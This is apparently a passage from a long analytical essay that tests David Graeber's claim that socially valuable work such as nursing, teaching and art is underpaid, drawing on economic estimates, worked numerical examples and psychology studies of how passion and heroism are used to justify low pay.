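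Together the nurses do £15.82 million worth of good and earn £3.2 million. The town also has five corporate lawyers, each worth £100,000 a year to clients and each earning that much. If all the nurses vanished, the town would lose more than thirty times as much as if all the lawyers vanished. But losing one lawyer would cost £100,000 and losing one nurse £32,000, and their pay differs in the same proportion. In this example, Graeber's vanishing test correctly compares the total value of the two occupations, while pay reflects the value of one worker in each, so the pay gap doesn't mean that anyone has misjudged the value of nursing.

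Peter Frase, from whom Graeber took his point about the nursing shortage, gave several answers in *The Ethic of Marginal Value* (2013). He first objected to the diamond example, because the De Beers cartel had kept diamond prices up for decades through marketing and buying up spare supply. This reply is weak because the puzzle about diamonds and water is centuries older than De Beers, and a cartel that restricts supply raises the price for the reason Tabarrok gave. Frase's better point was that Tabarrok had changed the subject by explaining what determines pay, when Graeber was comparing pay with the social value of work.

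Frase then argued that the theory fails even to explain pay. If nurses earn less than people in marketing because there are so many nurses, hospitals should have no trouble finding them, yet there was a shortage of nurses and no shortage of publicists. But he used the wrong figures for this, comparing managers in one industry with junior staff in another. He set 620,900 managers in advertising, marketing, public relations and sales against 2,590,600 "nurses", but the second figure counted nursing, psychiatric and home health aides, who need much less training than registered nurses.

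The shortage argument doesn't depend on those numbers, though. Suppose the hospital in the invented town can find only 80 nurses. One more nurse would do £50,000 worth of good, so on Tabarrok's account the hospital should raise its offer above £32,000 until it fills the posts or reaches £50,000. If pay stays at £32,000 and the posts stay empty, every nurse earns £18,000 less than the value of the least urgent nurse's work. A lasting shortage at a fixed wage is therefore evidence that nurses earn less than their marginal value. Frase attributed this to the relative power of workers and industries.

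Pay can also fall short without any shortage if an employer isn't paid for the work's value to other people. A nurse who stops an infection from spreading also protects people who will never pay the hospital. Economists call such an effect on third parties an *externality*, or a spillover. Tabarrok's principle is that pay follows the value of one more worker to whoever pays, and it doesn't cover how much that worker does for everyone else.

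### Two estimates of the gap

Graeber's first set of figures measures spillovers. It comes from *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, in which Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) asked whether income tax could move talented people into work that does more good. To answer that, they needed a spillover estimate for each profession, which they took from earlier studies.

The 2015 manuscript of the paper gives the full method. Lockwood and colleagues divided American workers into eleven skilled professions and a twelfth group for everybody else, which held 82 percent of the workforce. For each skilled profession, they looked for an estimate of its total spillover as a share of all income, then divided that by the profession's own share of income to get the spillover per dollar of pay. Finance workers earned 4.3 percent of all income and, on the estimate used, cost others 1.4 percent, or about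 −33 cents per dollar of pay.

| Profession | Spillover per $1 of pay, Graeber's list | Spillover per $1 of pay, from Lockwood and colleagues | Median pay in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +9 | +9.3 | $62,000 |
| Schoolteachers | +1 | +2.3 | $43,000 |
| Engineers | +0.2 | +0.2 | $73,000 |
| Managers | −0.8 | 0 | $83,000 |
| Lawyers | −0.2 | −0.1 | $113,000 |
| Finance | −1.5 | −0.3 | $85,000 |
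| Doctors and dentists | not listed | 0 (no estimate found) | $201,000 |
| Artists, writers, entertainers, athletes | not listed | 0 (no estimate found) | $40,000 |

Graeber gave the loss from finance as $1.80 per dollar of pay in his text and $1.50 in his list, and both are wrong. In a later version of the paper, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), the total loss from finance had become 1.5 percent of all income and the profession earned 4.6 percent, which again comes to a loss of about 33 cents per dollar of pay. He probably copied the percentage of national income as if it were dollars per dollar of pay. His −0.2 for lawyers also matches the percentage column. Not all the mistakes help his argument, since his figure for teachers is less than half of what the paper implies.

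Graeber's figure for advertisers, −0.3, came from a 2012 draft, according to his notes. At that stage the three economists had filled in a table with their own opinions and had not measured anything. Two put advertising at −0.3 and the third put it at zero.

Graeber also misread what the numbers mean. A spillover of zero means that the good a job does is about equal to its pay, not that the job is useless. On these estimates, a dollar of pay in finance still buys about 67 cents of net benefit. Graeber made the much stronger accusation that the industry takes more out of society than it puts in.

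The estimates are rough, as Lockwood and colleagues say repeatedly. They measure the loss from finance as the extra that investors pay managers who try to beat the market, compared with funds that just track it, and assume that all of it is waste. The figures for law and engineering come from a single study that compared countries' growth with the subjects their students chose. The figure for research, $9.30, is based on what people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research has given them. It falls to $1.50 under the narrowest alternative, which counts only the profits that universities bring to nearby firms.

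To value teaching, Lockwood and colleagues took an estimate that a year of schooling raises earnings by 10.5 percent, applied it to all workers, and subtracted what teachers earn. This is a plausible way to value a school system, but it counts everything that schools achieve as the work of teachers, including what the buildings, the textbooks and the pupils' own effort contribute.

Most of the caring work that interested Graeber isn't covered separately. Nurses, care assistants and nursery workers are all in a catch-all group, which got a spillover of zero. Graeber saw that a list of well-paid professions was of limited use to him, so he turned to a second source for the badly paid ones.

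The New Economics Foundation, a think tank that campaigns against inequality, published *A Bit Rich* in 2009, just after the financial crisis, while bailed-out banks were paying bonuses. The report compares six British jobs. It estimates that childcare workers generate £7 to £9.50 of benefit for every pound they are paid, hospital cleaners more than £10, and recycling workers £12. It also estimates that leading City bankers destroy £7 of value for every pound they create, and advertising executives £11.50.

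The foundation reached the £7 for childcare by valuing what parents gain from being able to work, and the £9.50 by adding the value of the social problems avoided when children get a better start. Both figures assume good childcare. For cleaners, the foundation counted the infections they prevent and a share of everything else the hospital achieves, but conceded that separating their contribution from the rest is almost impossible. For advertising, it took the agencies' own claims about the extra sales they produce and assigned the agencies a matching share of the costs of obesity, debt, anxiety and environmental damage. According to Naked Capitalism's *Hosptial cleaners are worth more than bankers* (2009), the figure for bankers depends on a guess at what the recession cost everybody else, so it would have been far lower in a calmer decade.

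The foundation also chose the six jobs to illustrate the problem, so they can't show a general pattern. A study of surgeons, airline pilots and people who send junk mail could have found the opposite. Graeber presented all six figures as value per pound of pay, while the foundation's summary gives the figures for the three well-paid jobs per pound of value created. This may be why his figure for tax accountants is £11.20 destroyed and the summary's is £47.

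Expressing social value per pound of pay also automatically makes badly paid jobs look better. A cleaner who earns £13,000 and generates £10 per pound does £130,000 worth of good a year. A surgeon who earns £100,000 and does £500,000 worth of good generates only £5 per pound, although she does almost four times as much good. Ranking jobs by this ratio is a reasonable way to find who earns less than they are worth, but it can't show that people who do more good earn less, which is what Graeber used it for.

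Tabarrok's objection applies to both estimates, since they mostly divide an occupation's total effect by its total pay, as Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, adds that one more person in an established profession will usually have less effect, good or bad, than the average member. The objection applies less to childcare than to cleaning. A nursery worker can look after only a few children, so as long as families are waiting for places, one more worker helps about as many parents as the previous one did.

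Lockwood gave a better example in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Inequality Economics*, because it concerns the effect of a single teacher. He said that replacing a bad teacher with an average one raises the class's total future pay by about $250,000 for each year of teaching. Median pay for a schoolteacher was $43,000. Because the gain comes from having a better teacher, it supports paying more to attract and keep good ones, but doesn't show that every teacher earns too little. It does suggest that schools and taxpayers pay much less for good teaching than it is worth, even by Tabarrok's standard.

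The evidence that creative work is underpaid is stronger for researchers than for artists. Researchers have the largest estimated spillover of the eleven skilled professions, but a lower median salary than engineers, managers and lawyers. Artists, writers, entertainers and athletes have the lowest median pay of the eleven, and their estimated spillover of zero is only a placeholder. Lockwood and colleagues thought there were good arguments that the arts benefit people beyond those who pay for them, but found no plausible way to estimate by how much. 80,000 Hours guesses that a more careful study would put both art and medicine above zero. Nobody has done that study for novelists, illustrators or musicians, so the claim that they earn less than their work is worth rests on the vanishing test and the opinions of people who enjoy their work.

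## Low pay because many people want the job

Novelists and illustrators could earn little even if everyone agreed that their work was very valuable, because so many people would like to do it. This can happen in any job that people like. Clement, who wrote to Graeber, evaluated grants at a public university in the American Midwest and thought the job was pointless. He left for a much lower-paid job with the local municipality, where the work was harder but at least partly interesting and useful. If there are enough people like Clement, the municipality can fill its posts without matching the university's pay.

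### Smith's butchers and a thousand illustrators

Adam Smith gave the classic account of why popular work pays less in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought that people who are free to choose a trade leave the worse ones and crowd into the better ones until the overall advantages of each are about equal. Besides pay, he counted how pleasant the work is, how hard and expensive it is to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves and how likely a beginner is to succeed. Butchers earned more than most tradesmen because theirs was "a brutal and an odious business". He remarked that people who hunt or fish for a living, as others do for fun, are all very poor.

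When a job is more pleasant than others at the same pay, too many people apply for it. The employer can then cut the pay until the last person it needs is only just willing to take the job. The resulting gap in pay is the compensating differential. If everyone had the same tastes, the lower pay would exactly offset the extra pleasure, and nobody would be better off in the pleasant job. Because tastes differ, some people are better off in it.

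Suppose anyone can earn 40,000 a year in an office. A thousand people could also work as illustrators, and the value they place on the work itself, on top of the pay, is spread evenly from 0 to 20,000 a year. Publishers have 250 posts to fill. The 250 keenest people value the work at 15,000 to 20,000, and the least keen of them will leave the office only if the wage plus 15,000 is at least 40,000. Publishers therefore have to pay 25,000. The keenest illustrator is 5,000 better off than in the office, and the least keen is no better off. The average gain is 2,500, so the total worker surplus is 625,000 a year.

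If 5,000 people want the same 250 posts, with their valuations spread in the same way, the 250 keenest all value the work at 19,000 or more, so the publishers need to pay only 21,000. The average gain falls to 500 and the total surplus to 125,000, a fifth of what it was, even though these illustrators like their work more than the earlier ones did. Their pleasure in the work is worth 4.875 million a year to them, but they give up 4.75 million a year in wages to do it. The publishers keep that money or, if they compete hard with one another, pass it on to readers through cheaper books. Cutting the number of posts, as automation might, lowers the wage in the same way as adding applicants.

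| People who want the work | Posts | Last person hired values it at | Wage | Total worker surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 625,000 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 19,000 | 21,000 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 8,100,000 |

In the last row, publishers need 900 illustrators, so they must recruit people who hardly care about illustration. The wage is almost as high as in the office, but the total surplus is thirteen times as large as with 250 posts, because most of the 900 would have taken the job for much less. A very low wage is therefore a sign that the *last* person hired loves the work, but it is a poor guide to how much the whole group would lose if the work disappeared.

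Nursing and teaching employ millions of people, so they can't recruit only those who most want the work. This fits the evidence that carers give up about 5 to 10 percent of their pay. Illustrators could give up far more, even if the average person would sacrifice very little to draw for a living. So competition for jobs probably explains more of the low pay in small, glamorous occupations than in caring work.

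Graeber objected to the general idea in a note, arguing that if danger raised pay, the best-paid workers in America would be loggers or fishermen, and in Britain farmers. But Smith's reasoning applies to people who could do either job. A logger might otherwise drive a truck or work on a building site, so the question is whether he earns more in the forest than he would in those jobs, not whether he earns more than a surgeon.

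### A few stars and many second jobs

All the illustrators in the example earn the same, but in the real arts a few people earn a great deal and most earn little. The American economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). A recording costs about as much to make for a thousand listeners as for ten million, and most people would rather hear the best singer than two who are nearly as good. The best singer can therefore take most of the market, so a small difference in talent becomes an enormous difference in income. Nursing has no superstars in this sense because a nurse can look after only a few patients at once.

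The pay of artists is hard to interpret because a few earn far more than the rest. Suppose that one novelist in a hundred earns 2 million a year and the other 99 earn 10,000. The typical novelist earns 30,000 less than an office worker on 40,000. But the average novelist earns 29,900, so a beginner with the same chance of success as anyone else gives up only about 10,000 in expected pay. The rest of the gap reflects her chance of earning 2 million, not how much she likes writing. Adam Smith thought that young people overrate their luck. A beginner who believed that the odds were two in a hundred would expect to earn 49,800, and might choose novels over the office for the money alone.

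The French sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger reviewed the research on artists' careers in "Artistic Labor Markets and Careers" (1999). Artists tended to be younger and better educated than other workers, to hold several jobs at once and to be unemployed more. They earned less than people with similar schooling, and their incomes were more unequal. Menger pointed out that theatres, film companies and similar employers hire by the project, so they can draw on a large pool of artists without paying them between jobs. Artists also find out how good they are only by trying, which gives them a reason to keep going for years.

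Some economists doubt that artists are so badly off. Randall Filer used the 1980 American census in "The 'Starving Artist'" (1986) and found little or no loss of earnings compared with similar workers. But the census recorded only people's main job, so a painter who mostly waited on tables counted as a waiter, which leaves out many of the people Menger had in mind.

Academics are in a similar position, though Graeber used them to show that education doesn't determine pay. He pointed to thousands of Americans with PhDs who teach on casual contracts and live below the poverty line, some of them on food stamps. Their low pay is also almost exactly what Smith would have predicted for a job that many people with PhDs badly want and few can get.

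### What scientists and other workers give up

It is hard to show that anyone accepts less pay for more interesting work, because the most able people tend to get jobs that are both interesting and well paid. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern addressed this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He collected the offers that biologists received at the end of their postdoctoral training, when many had several. Some of the jobs let scientists pursue and publish their own research, and others did not.

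A strong biologist might get three offers of $95,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $105,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker one might get one offer of $70,000 with publishing and three of $80,000 without it. Across all eight offers, the jobs with publishing would pay $2,500 more on average, even though each biologist would have to give up $10,000 to take one. Stern found that the more scientific jobs paid less only when he compared offers made to the same person, and this was still true when he left out the universities.

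These are real offers, so they are better evidence than answers about hypothetical jobs. But scientists may accept lower pay for reasons other than the pleasure of research. Publishing papers builds a reputation that can lead to a higher salary later, so part of the pay they give up may be an investment. The offers also reflect the lowest pay that employers thought would attract enough scientists, which depends on the last scientist they needed to hire and not on how much the average one valued the freedom.

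The Good Science Project, which campaigns to improve how the United States funds science, quotes a report on stipends from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. A first-year postdoctoral researcher got $56,484 in the 2023 fiscal year, much less than in industry, and the stipend had not kept up with inflation. The campaigners worried about who would be left to do basic research. If people were leaving, the stipend was too low for their love of science to make up the difference, and competition among willing scientists can't explain that part of the gap.

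Van der Meer and Wielers (2024), in *The Value of Meaningful Work*, looked at whether workers in general also give up pay for purpose. They used two surveys from 2015, one of 28,746 workers in 35 European countries and the other of 18,742 workers around the world, and scored the purpose of each job from 1 to 5. The European score combined the feeling of doing useful work with the feeling of work well done, and the worldwide score combined helping people with being useful to society.

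People in better-paid occupations tended to report more purpose. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was about 0.7 in the European survey and 0.2 to 0.3 in the other. Doctors and other health professionals scored 4.49 for purpose, while assembly workers and labourers scored 3.94. But well-paid jobs also tend to offer more freedom, more chance to use skills and better relations with colleagues. When van der Meer and Wielers compared people whose jobs were alike in these ways, those with higher incomes reported slightly less purpose.

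People with higher pay reported very slightly less purpose. In the European estimate, doubling someone's pay goes with a drop of about 0.01 points in purpose. In the worldwide survey, people in the top tenth of incomes scored about 0.14 points lower than similar people in the bottom tenth.

Their other method gives far too high a value for purpose. They estimated how much purpose and pay each add to job satisfaction, which lets one calculate how much extra pay would make up for a loss of purpose. Taken literally, the European figures imply that one more point of purpose is worth a sixteenfold difference in income, a trade hardly anyone would accept in an actual job offer. A likely reason is that contented people rate everything about their jobs highly, including purpose, and no survey of this kind can separate that tendency from how much income they would give up for purpose.

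Van der Meer and Wielers found no consistent support for Graeber's claim that useful jobs are underpaid. When they tested whether occupations with high average pay had less purpose, different measures of income gave opposite answers. They also pointed out that workers' liking for useful jobs gives employers a chance to pay less, but whether employers do so depends on how many people want the jobs and how many jobs there are.

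### Translators, programmers and interns

Graeber came closest to the economists' account when he wrote about work that people do for free. Geoff Shullenberger, who taught writing at New York University, had argued in reply to the 2013 essay that businesses increasingly feel they shouldn't have to pay for work that is gratifying in any way. Translation is an example. Hardly anyone would translate a dry business document for fun, but someone might do it to improve their French. So, Graeber wrote, most executives who need a translation first try to find someone who will do it for free, though they will pay a handsome salary to a vice president for creative development who does nothing.

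The gratification can be very slight. A freelance translator who wrote to Graeber thought that nearly all the academic papers they had translated were of no discernible value to humanity. Even so, a small private reason for doing a task can lower its pay if enough people share that reason and can do the work in their spare time. Graeber emphasized what the executives felt entitled to, but a company can get free translation only if somebody offers it, so the number of willing translators matters too.

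His other example was software. Pablo, a programmer, had given Graeber the term "duct taping" for the tedious job of making pieces of software work together when they weren't designed to. Twenty years earlier, Pablo said, companies had written their own core software. Now they took it free from open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, and hired programmers almost entirely for duct taping. The programmers did this dull work in office hours and the interesting work at night, unpaid. Because the core software was free, companies didn't invest in it, so it stayed rough and unfinished and needed more duct taping.

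This fits Smith's explanation of wages. The dull work is paid because nobody volunteers for it, while enough people enjoy the interesting work to bring its pay down to zero. Pay can fall that far because the programmers keep their day jobs and give up only their evenings, whereas an illustrator has to give up office work altogether. But Pablo's account is too simple. Through the mid-2010s, the Linux Foundation, which supports the best-known open-source project, attributed less than a fifth of the changes to Linux's core code to unpaid developers. Companies paid for most of the rest, presumably because they needed particular features sooner than volunteers would supply them.

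Pablo expected journalism to go the same way, with amateurs writing the news and the money moving to public relations. Graeber thought this had already begun, but he said he wanted only to document the attitude behind it, not to untangle the labour arrangements. So even here, he does not offer a theory of oversupply.

Unpaid internships are a clear case of people accepting less pay to get attractive work. Utne Reader's *No-Wage Slaves* summarises an article that the journalist Jim Frederick wrote for the cultural criticism magazine *The Baffler* in the late 1990s. According to Frederick, MTV used 150 to 200 unpaid interns at a time, each working at least two days a week. Together they did at least the work of 60 to 80 full-time employees.

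An unpaid year works like an entrance fee. Suppose a magazine editor and an office worker both earn 40,000 a year, and a graduate would enjoy the magazine work as much as an extra 15,000 a year. An unpaid year at the magazine costs her 25,000, which is the office salary she gives up minus the value of her enjoyment. If she then gets an editor's job and keeps it for five years, she gains 75,000, enough to offset three unpaid years. Applicants can therefore compete away the benefit of a pleasant job without its salary ever falling.

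She also needs something to live on for those three years. In the illustrator example, the jobs go to the people who value them most, but when entry is unpaid, they go to people who value them enough and whose parents can pay the rent. A poorer applicant who would have loved the work more stays in the office. The mechanic's child in Graeber's 2007 essay faces this barrier, and he thought that even a liberal arts degree didn't remove it. In *Bullshit Jobs* he added the cost of living in New York or San Francisco during those years.

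Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, quoted a writer who found it odd that people would work unpaid in journalism with no guarantee of a job afterwards. The writer thought journalism was meant to be for ordinary people but was coming to suit the well-off best. If that is right, low pay at the bottom of such professions reflects what well-off families will spend on their children's careers, and it can't show how much most people would give up for the work.

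### Scarce nurses and plentiful lawyers

Competition for jobs does not obviously explain why, in Graeber's example, scarce nurses earn less than plentiful lawyers. He took the surplus of lawyers from a 2016 *Houston Chronicle* report that a glut was hurting many people's job prospects. But law graduates and corporate lawyers are different groups. Starting salaries in American law fall into two clusters, a high one at big corporate firms and a much lower, more crowded one at small firms and in public service. The big firms compete for graduates of a few leading schools and ignore most of the others, so the glut can hold down pay in the lower cluster without affecting the higher one.

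A shortage should also push pay up, but it doesn't determine which job pays more. If nurses' pay rises from $70,000 to $75,000 in a shortage while lawyers' pay falls from $130,000 to $120,000 in a glut, supply and demand are working as they should, and the lawyers still earn $45,000 more. Law school takes three years after a first degree, and Smith would have expected a lawyer's pay to cover that.

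None of this explains why a shortage would last for years without pay rising enough to end it. One reason is that nurses often have few employers to choose from. In the invented town, 80 nurses earn £32,000 each, and filling a vacancy would do £50,000 worth of good. Suppose the town's hospital is the only one for miles. It has to offer £33,000 to attract another nurse, and because it can't pay her more than the others, it must also give all 80 a £1,000 rise. Hiring her therefore costs £113,000, so the hospital leaves the post empty, complains of a shortage and keeps the wage where it is. If the town had ten hospitals, nurses could leave for better offers, and each hospital would have much less room to hold pay down.

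There is good evidence that this happens. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) studied American hospitals for military veterans after a new law changed how they set nurses' pay, and estimated that a 10 percent raise brought in only about 1 percent more nurses in the short run. Prager and Schmitt (2021) found that pay for nurses and pharmacy workers grew more slowly after mergers that left an area with far fewer competing hospitals. However, Matsudaira (2014) found that when California made nursing homes hire more nurse aides, the homes did so without raising wages. Aides need little training and can easily work elsewhere, so employers may have less power over them than over registered nurses.

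This is close to what Frase meant by the power of workers and industries, though an economist can fairly call it supply and demand. His extreme case was high finance, which he thought had extracted large sums from the rest of the economy and shared them with a privileged group of its employees. Corporate lawyers sell their services to industries like finance, while nurses work for hospitals that may face little competition in hiring them.

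Licensing is a weaker explanation. American lawyers and nurses both need a licence, so licensing alone can't explain the pay gap between them. It does help explain why doctors, Graeber's most obvious exception, are well paid, because long training and a limited number of hospital training places keep their numbers down. In nursing, the bottleneck is often the schools, which turn away thousands of qualified applicants a year, partly because they can't find enough teachers. Hospitals can therefore be short of nurses even when many people want the job, and the applicants who can't get into nursing school don't lower hospital wages.

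Public budgets matter most where the government is the main employer. In Britain, ministers capped pay rises for most public employees at 1 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, and by the end tens of thousands of nursing posts in England were vacant. Hospitals couldn't raise pay much to fill them, even if another nurse was worth more to them than the salary. Some paid agencies higher rates for temporary nurses, which suggests that they would have paid permanent staff more if they could. A fixed budget therefore explains how low pay and empty posts can exist together, but ministers chose the limit, and what they and voters thought nurses deserved could have affected that choice.

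## Pay, respect and the belief that good work is its own reward

Graeber used the squeeze on British public pay as an example. He wrote that nurses, firefighters and bus drivers lost real income for eight years, until some full-time nurses depended on food banks. He also wrote that members of the governing party cheered in Parliament after voting down a rise. The party was indulgent about bankers' pay, and it stayed popular. The number of people who want to be nurses can't explain the cheering. Graeber thought many voters felt that sacrifices for the common good should come mostly from people whose choice of job had already shown they were willing to make them.

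People often argue that teachers shouldn't earn as much as lawyers, because high pay would attract greedy people to teaching. Graeber thought this would make some sense if people applied it consistently, but he had yet to hear anyone say it about doctors.

### Half of an argument for equal pay

Graeber suspected that the public had absorbed part of an argument for paying everyone the same. He took the argument from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, and admitted that his summary was crude. It runs like this:

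1. Some people produce more because they are talented. Talent is a gift, and having one gift is no reason to get another.
2. Some produce more because they work harder. The capacity for hard work may also be a gift, and it is usually impossible to say how much of the effort is a free choice.
3. Of those who do choose to work harder, some want to benefit society and others want a larger share for themselves.
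4. Giving extra money to people who wanted to benefit society would defeat their purpose, so only selfish people have any claim to it.
5. Nobody can sort workers by motive, so society has to reward extra effort in everyone or in no one. If it has to disappoint somebody, it should disappoint the selfish.
6. So nobody should earn more for working harder or producing more.

Graeber thinks popular morality has kept the two steps about selfish and unselfish motives and dropped the rest of the argument. People believe they *can* sort workers by motive, just by looking at the job. They presume a corporate lawyer is in it for the money and may as well have it, while a nursery teacher is an altruist who doesn't need it. An argument for equal pay ends up justifying the pay gap between them.

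The remaining steps don't quite explain the pattern Graeber wanted to explain. They rule out giving altruists a larger share than other people, but they don't imply that altruists should get a smaller one. A nursery teacher can pay her rent without undermining her aim of helping children. To think she should earn less than an ordinary wage, people must also believe that the pleasure of helping is a kind of payment.

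### Work as sacrifice

Graeber thought the belief that good work is its own reward came from the idea that work is supposed to be painful. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall defined labour as exertion undertaken at least partly for some good other than the pleasure of doing it. By that definition, a task someone enjoys is hardly work, and paying for it seems unnecessary. Graeber saw this attitude among academics. Most of them chose their careers because they loved ideas, but over coffee they complained about administration, as if that were their real job and thinking an occasional pleasure.

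Graeber's history of this attitude is long and speculative. Aristotle held that work made people worse. But in medieval Northern Europe, nearly everyone, including the children of nobles, spent seven to fifteen years in service in someone else's household. A Venetian visitor to England around 1500 was shocked that families sent children away at seven or nine, and was told that it taught them better manners. Young people became adults through paid work under a master, and afterwards expected to marry and run a farm or workshop of their own.

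Capitalism made this stage of life permanent for many workers, who never got a household or shop of their own. Puritan employers then taught that labour was both a punishment and a way to be saved. In the nineteenth century the essayist Thomas Carlyle preached a "Gospel of Work" and held that noble work was rewarded in heaven, though he accepted that the poor needed fair wages to live on.

Workers had a rival idea, that labour created all wealth and so gave them a claim to it. Abraham Lincoln told Congress much the same in 1861. Graeber thought the idea's fatal flaw was that it pictured labour as a man making things in a factory. Even in Dickens's time, working-class districts housed more maids, cooks, nurses and cab drivers than factory hands. From the 1890s, industrialists such as the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie campaigned to convince Americans that capital created wealth, and within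 a generation they had largely succeeded. Workers who no longer saw themselves as the source of wealth fell back on the older belief that suffering at work builds character. Graeber concluded that people get dignity from their jobs *because* they hate them. Both ideas undervalue caring work, since it produces no object and is too gratifying to count as a sacrifice.

This may explain where an attitude came from, but it isn't evidence that the attitude sets anybody's wages. If people believed that misery deserved money, they would also want to pay hotel cleaners and warehouse labourers handsomely, and they don't. Graeber could reply that such workers have the satisfaction of knowing they are useful. But in the working conditions surveys, labourers and refuse workers were among the Europeans most likely to feel that their work was useless. Low demand for their skills explains their low pay better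 than any theory about virtue.

### Moral envy

Graeber's second explanation is less about fairness and more about spite. He introduced it with a story from Plutarch. When the Athenians were voting on which politician to banish, an illiterate man who didn't recognise Aristides asked him to write "Aristides" on his ballot. The man had no complaint against Aristides but was tired of hearing everyone call him "the Just".

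Graeber saw the same feeling at college. A left-wing friend had lost all respect for a famous activist because he kept an expensive flat for his ex-wife and child instead of giving the money to the poor. Graeber pointed out that the activist gave the poor almost everything he had, while the friend gave them nothing. The friend took offence and may never have spoken to him again. His reaction was moral envy, since the activist's generosity annoyed him because he agreed that it was admirable.

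Graeber's main political example was the American car industry. In the 2008 crisis, the government rescued both the banks and the carmakers. Graeber wrote that bankers faced no sanctions despite public fury over their bonuses, whereas assembly-line workers earning $28 an hour had to give up pay and benefits while the public called them coddled. He imagined someone who fills in pointless forms all day resenting car workers for wanting a dental plan when they already get to make cars, which Americans need and love.

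Graeber overstated the contrast. The Treasury did limit the pay of top executives at the firms that took the most public money, and General Motors lost its chief executive and cut thousands of office jobs. The resentment may also have had a simpler motive, ordinary envy. Many taxpayers had worse health cover and pensions than the workers they were rescuing, and the newspaper report that Graeber quotes mentions envy of the workers' "job protection and health benefits".

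Teachers are his other example. American conservatives attack them as spoiled and overpaid, although school administrators have more say over the policies that conservatives dislike. Graeber cites the writer Eli Horowitz, who noticed that the few complaints about administrators died out almost as soon as they began. Graeber thought this was because teachers had openly chosen to do good, so a strike for better pay looked like hypocrisy. He granted that Republicans have a reason to attack teachers' unions, which are a mainstay of the Democratic Party. But he thought the unions represented administrators too, so politics alone couldn't explain the choice of target. This isn't convincing, since teachers make up the large majority of members. Most Americans also don't seem to share the resentment. In 2018, the year *Bullshit Jobs* came out, the annual poll by the educators' association PDK found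 that about two-thirds thought teachers' salaries were too low.

Graeber saw the military as the exception. Soldiers do high-minded work with health care and education benefits, yet resenting them is taboo on the American right. He suggested this is because their sacrifice is real, since a large share of them end up homeless, jobless or addicted. Most American veterans don't, and veterans are usually less likely than other Americans to be unemployed. Graeber's other explanation is better. A truck driver's daughter who wants to do something unselfish and still see a dentist can join the army, but she can't afford the unpaid years that lead to a career in human rights law. People may forgive others for having noble work if they could have had it themselves. But this doesn't explain the hostility to teachers, since teaching has long been open to working-class children.

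### Excusing bad treatment

Psychologists have tested the core of this theory more carefully than Graeber did. In *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (2020), Kim, Campbell and colleagues examined whether people find it more acceptable to treat workers badly if the workers love their jobs. Their studies had more than 2,400 participants, including students and managers. According to Duke University's press release *Love your job?* (2019), some participants read about an artist who was passionate about his job and others about one who was less so. The first group thought it more legitimate for the artist's boss to call him away from a day in the park with his family, or to have him clean the office bathroom.

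The effect also appeared when nobody mentioned passion. Participants thought it more legitimate to exploit an artist or a social worker than a shop assistant or a debt collector, because they presumed that artists and social workers loved their jobs. This is close to what Graeber described, since people infer motives from the job title and then adjust what they think the worker is owed.

Kim and colleagues found two beliefs behind the judgement. The first, that work is its own reward for passionate workers, is almost word for word Graeber's explanation. The second, that these workers would have volunteered for the extra task anyway, is closer to the economists' account because it is a guess about what the worker would accept. An executive who offers a translator no pay may think translators deserve none, or may simply expect one of them to say yes, and the experiments suggest that both thoughts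 are common.

People also infer passion from mistreatment. Participants who read about a doctoral student whose adviser verbally abused her and set unreasonable deadlines thought she must be more passionate than a student whose adviser treated her properly. The effect of presumed passion was strongest in people who believed that the world is basically just. So onlookers may take bad treatment as a sign that the worker has some hidden reward, and this makes the low pay of carers and artists look fair, whatever caused it.

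These studies measured opinions about fictional bosses, and mostly about unpaid favours rather than salaries. They show that the attitude exists, but not whether it affects wages.

Praise can have a similar effect. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *The consequences of heroization for exploitation*, ran nine studies of what happens when people call nurses, teachers and soldiers heroes. As Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Study suggests hero label may lead to exploitation of nurses*, participants who saw images of a profession as heroes were more likely than those who saw neutral images to expect its workers to volunteer for sacrifices, such as a pay cut or an extra class each week for teachers. They also tended to object less to policies that would impose such sacrifices. Participants expected a veteran in a civilian job to accept outdated protective equipment more readily than someone with no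 military past. This suggests a limit to Graeber's exception for soldiers, since people may not resent soldiers but still think it fine to ask a great deal of them.

Other research conflicts with this. The University of Kent's *Hard to be a Hero* project found that heroes got more support when they made demands, although the hypothesis was that they would get less. The findings may differ partly because the public can tell from a demand, but not from a policy imposed from above, that the heroes don't want to sacrifice themselves any further.

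During the pandemic, when people in Britain stood on their doorsteps each week to applaud carers, some carers saw this recognition as a poor substitute for better conditions. *Clapping for carers in the Covid‐19 crisis* covers a British survey in which 815 respondents added comments of their own. Only 22 mentioned heroism, but most of those rejected the idea as false and as a way for those in charge to avoid criticism for treating staff badly. One nurse wrote that "calling us heroes just makes other people feel better when we die".

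### What candidates dare to ask for

The belief that good work is its own reward can lower pay even if no employer acts on it, as long as workers expect employers to hold it. *Pay suppression in social impact contexts* (Hussain, Pitesa and colleagues, 2024) examines employers who advertise the good they do for humanity. Earlier researchers had assumed that candidates accept less from such employers because they expect meaningful work. Across five studies, including an experiment in an online labour market, Hussain and colleagues found another reason. Candidates thought that asking for more money would make them look as if they cared about the wrong things, but they did not hold back over other benefits. Candidates who read about an employer's social impact were 32 percent less likely to negotiate, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Do altruistic employers purposely pay lower salaries?*

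This matters for anyone who uses low pay to work out how much people value a job. The woman who takes £24,000 at the nursery instead of £30,000 at the insurance office seems to value looking after children at £6,000 a year or more. But if the nursery would have paid £28,000, and she didn't ask for fear of seeming greedy, part of the gap has nothing to do with what she enjoys. The inference still holds in one respect, because she did turn down the insurance office, but it fails for a candidate who never learned that she could have had more. That candidate may think low pay comes with such work, and the nursery keeps £4,000 that competition for the job would not have forced her to give up.

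### Whether higher pay attracts less dedicated people

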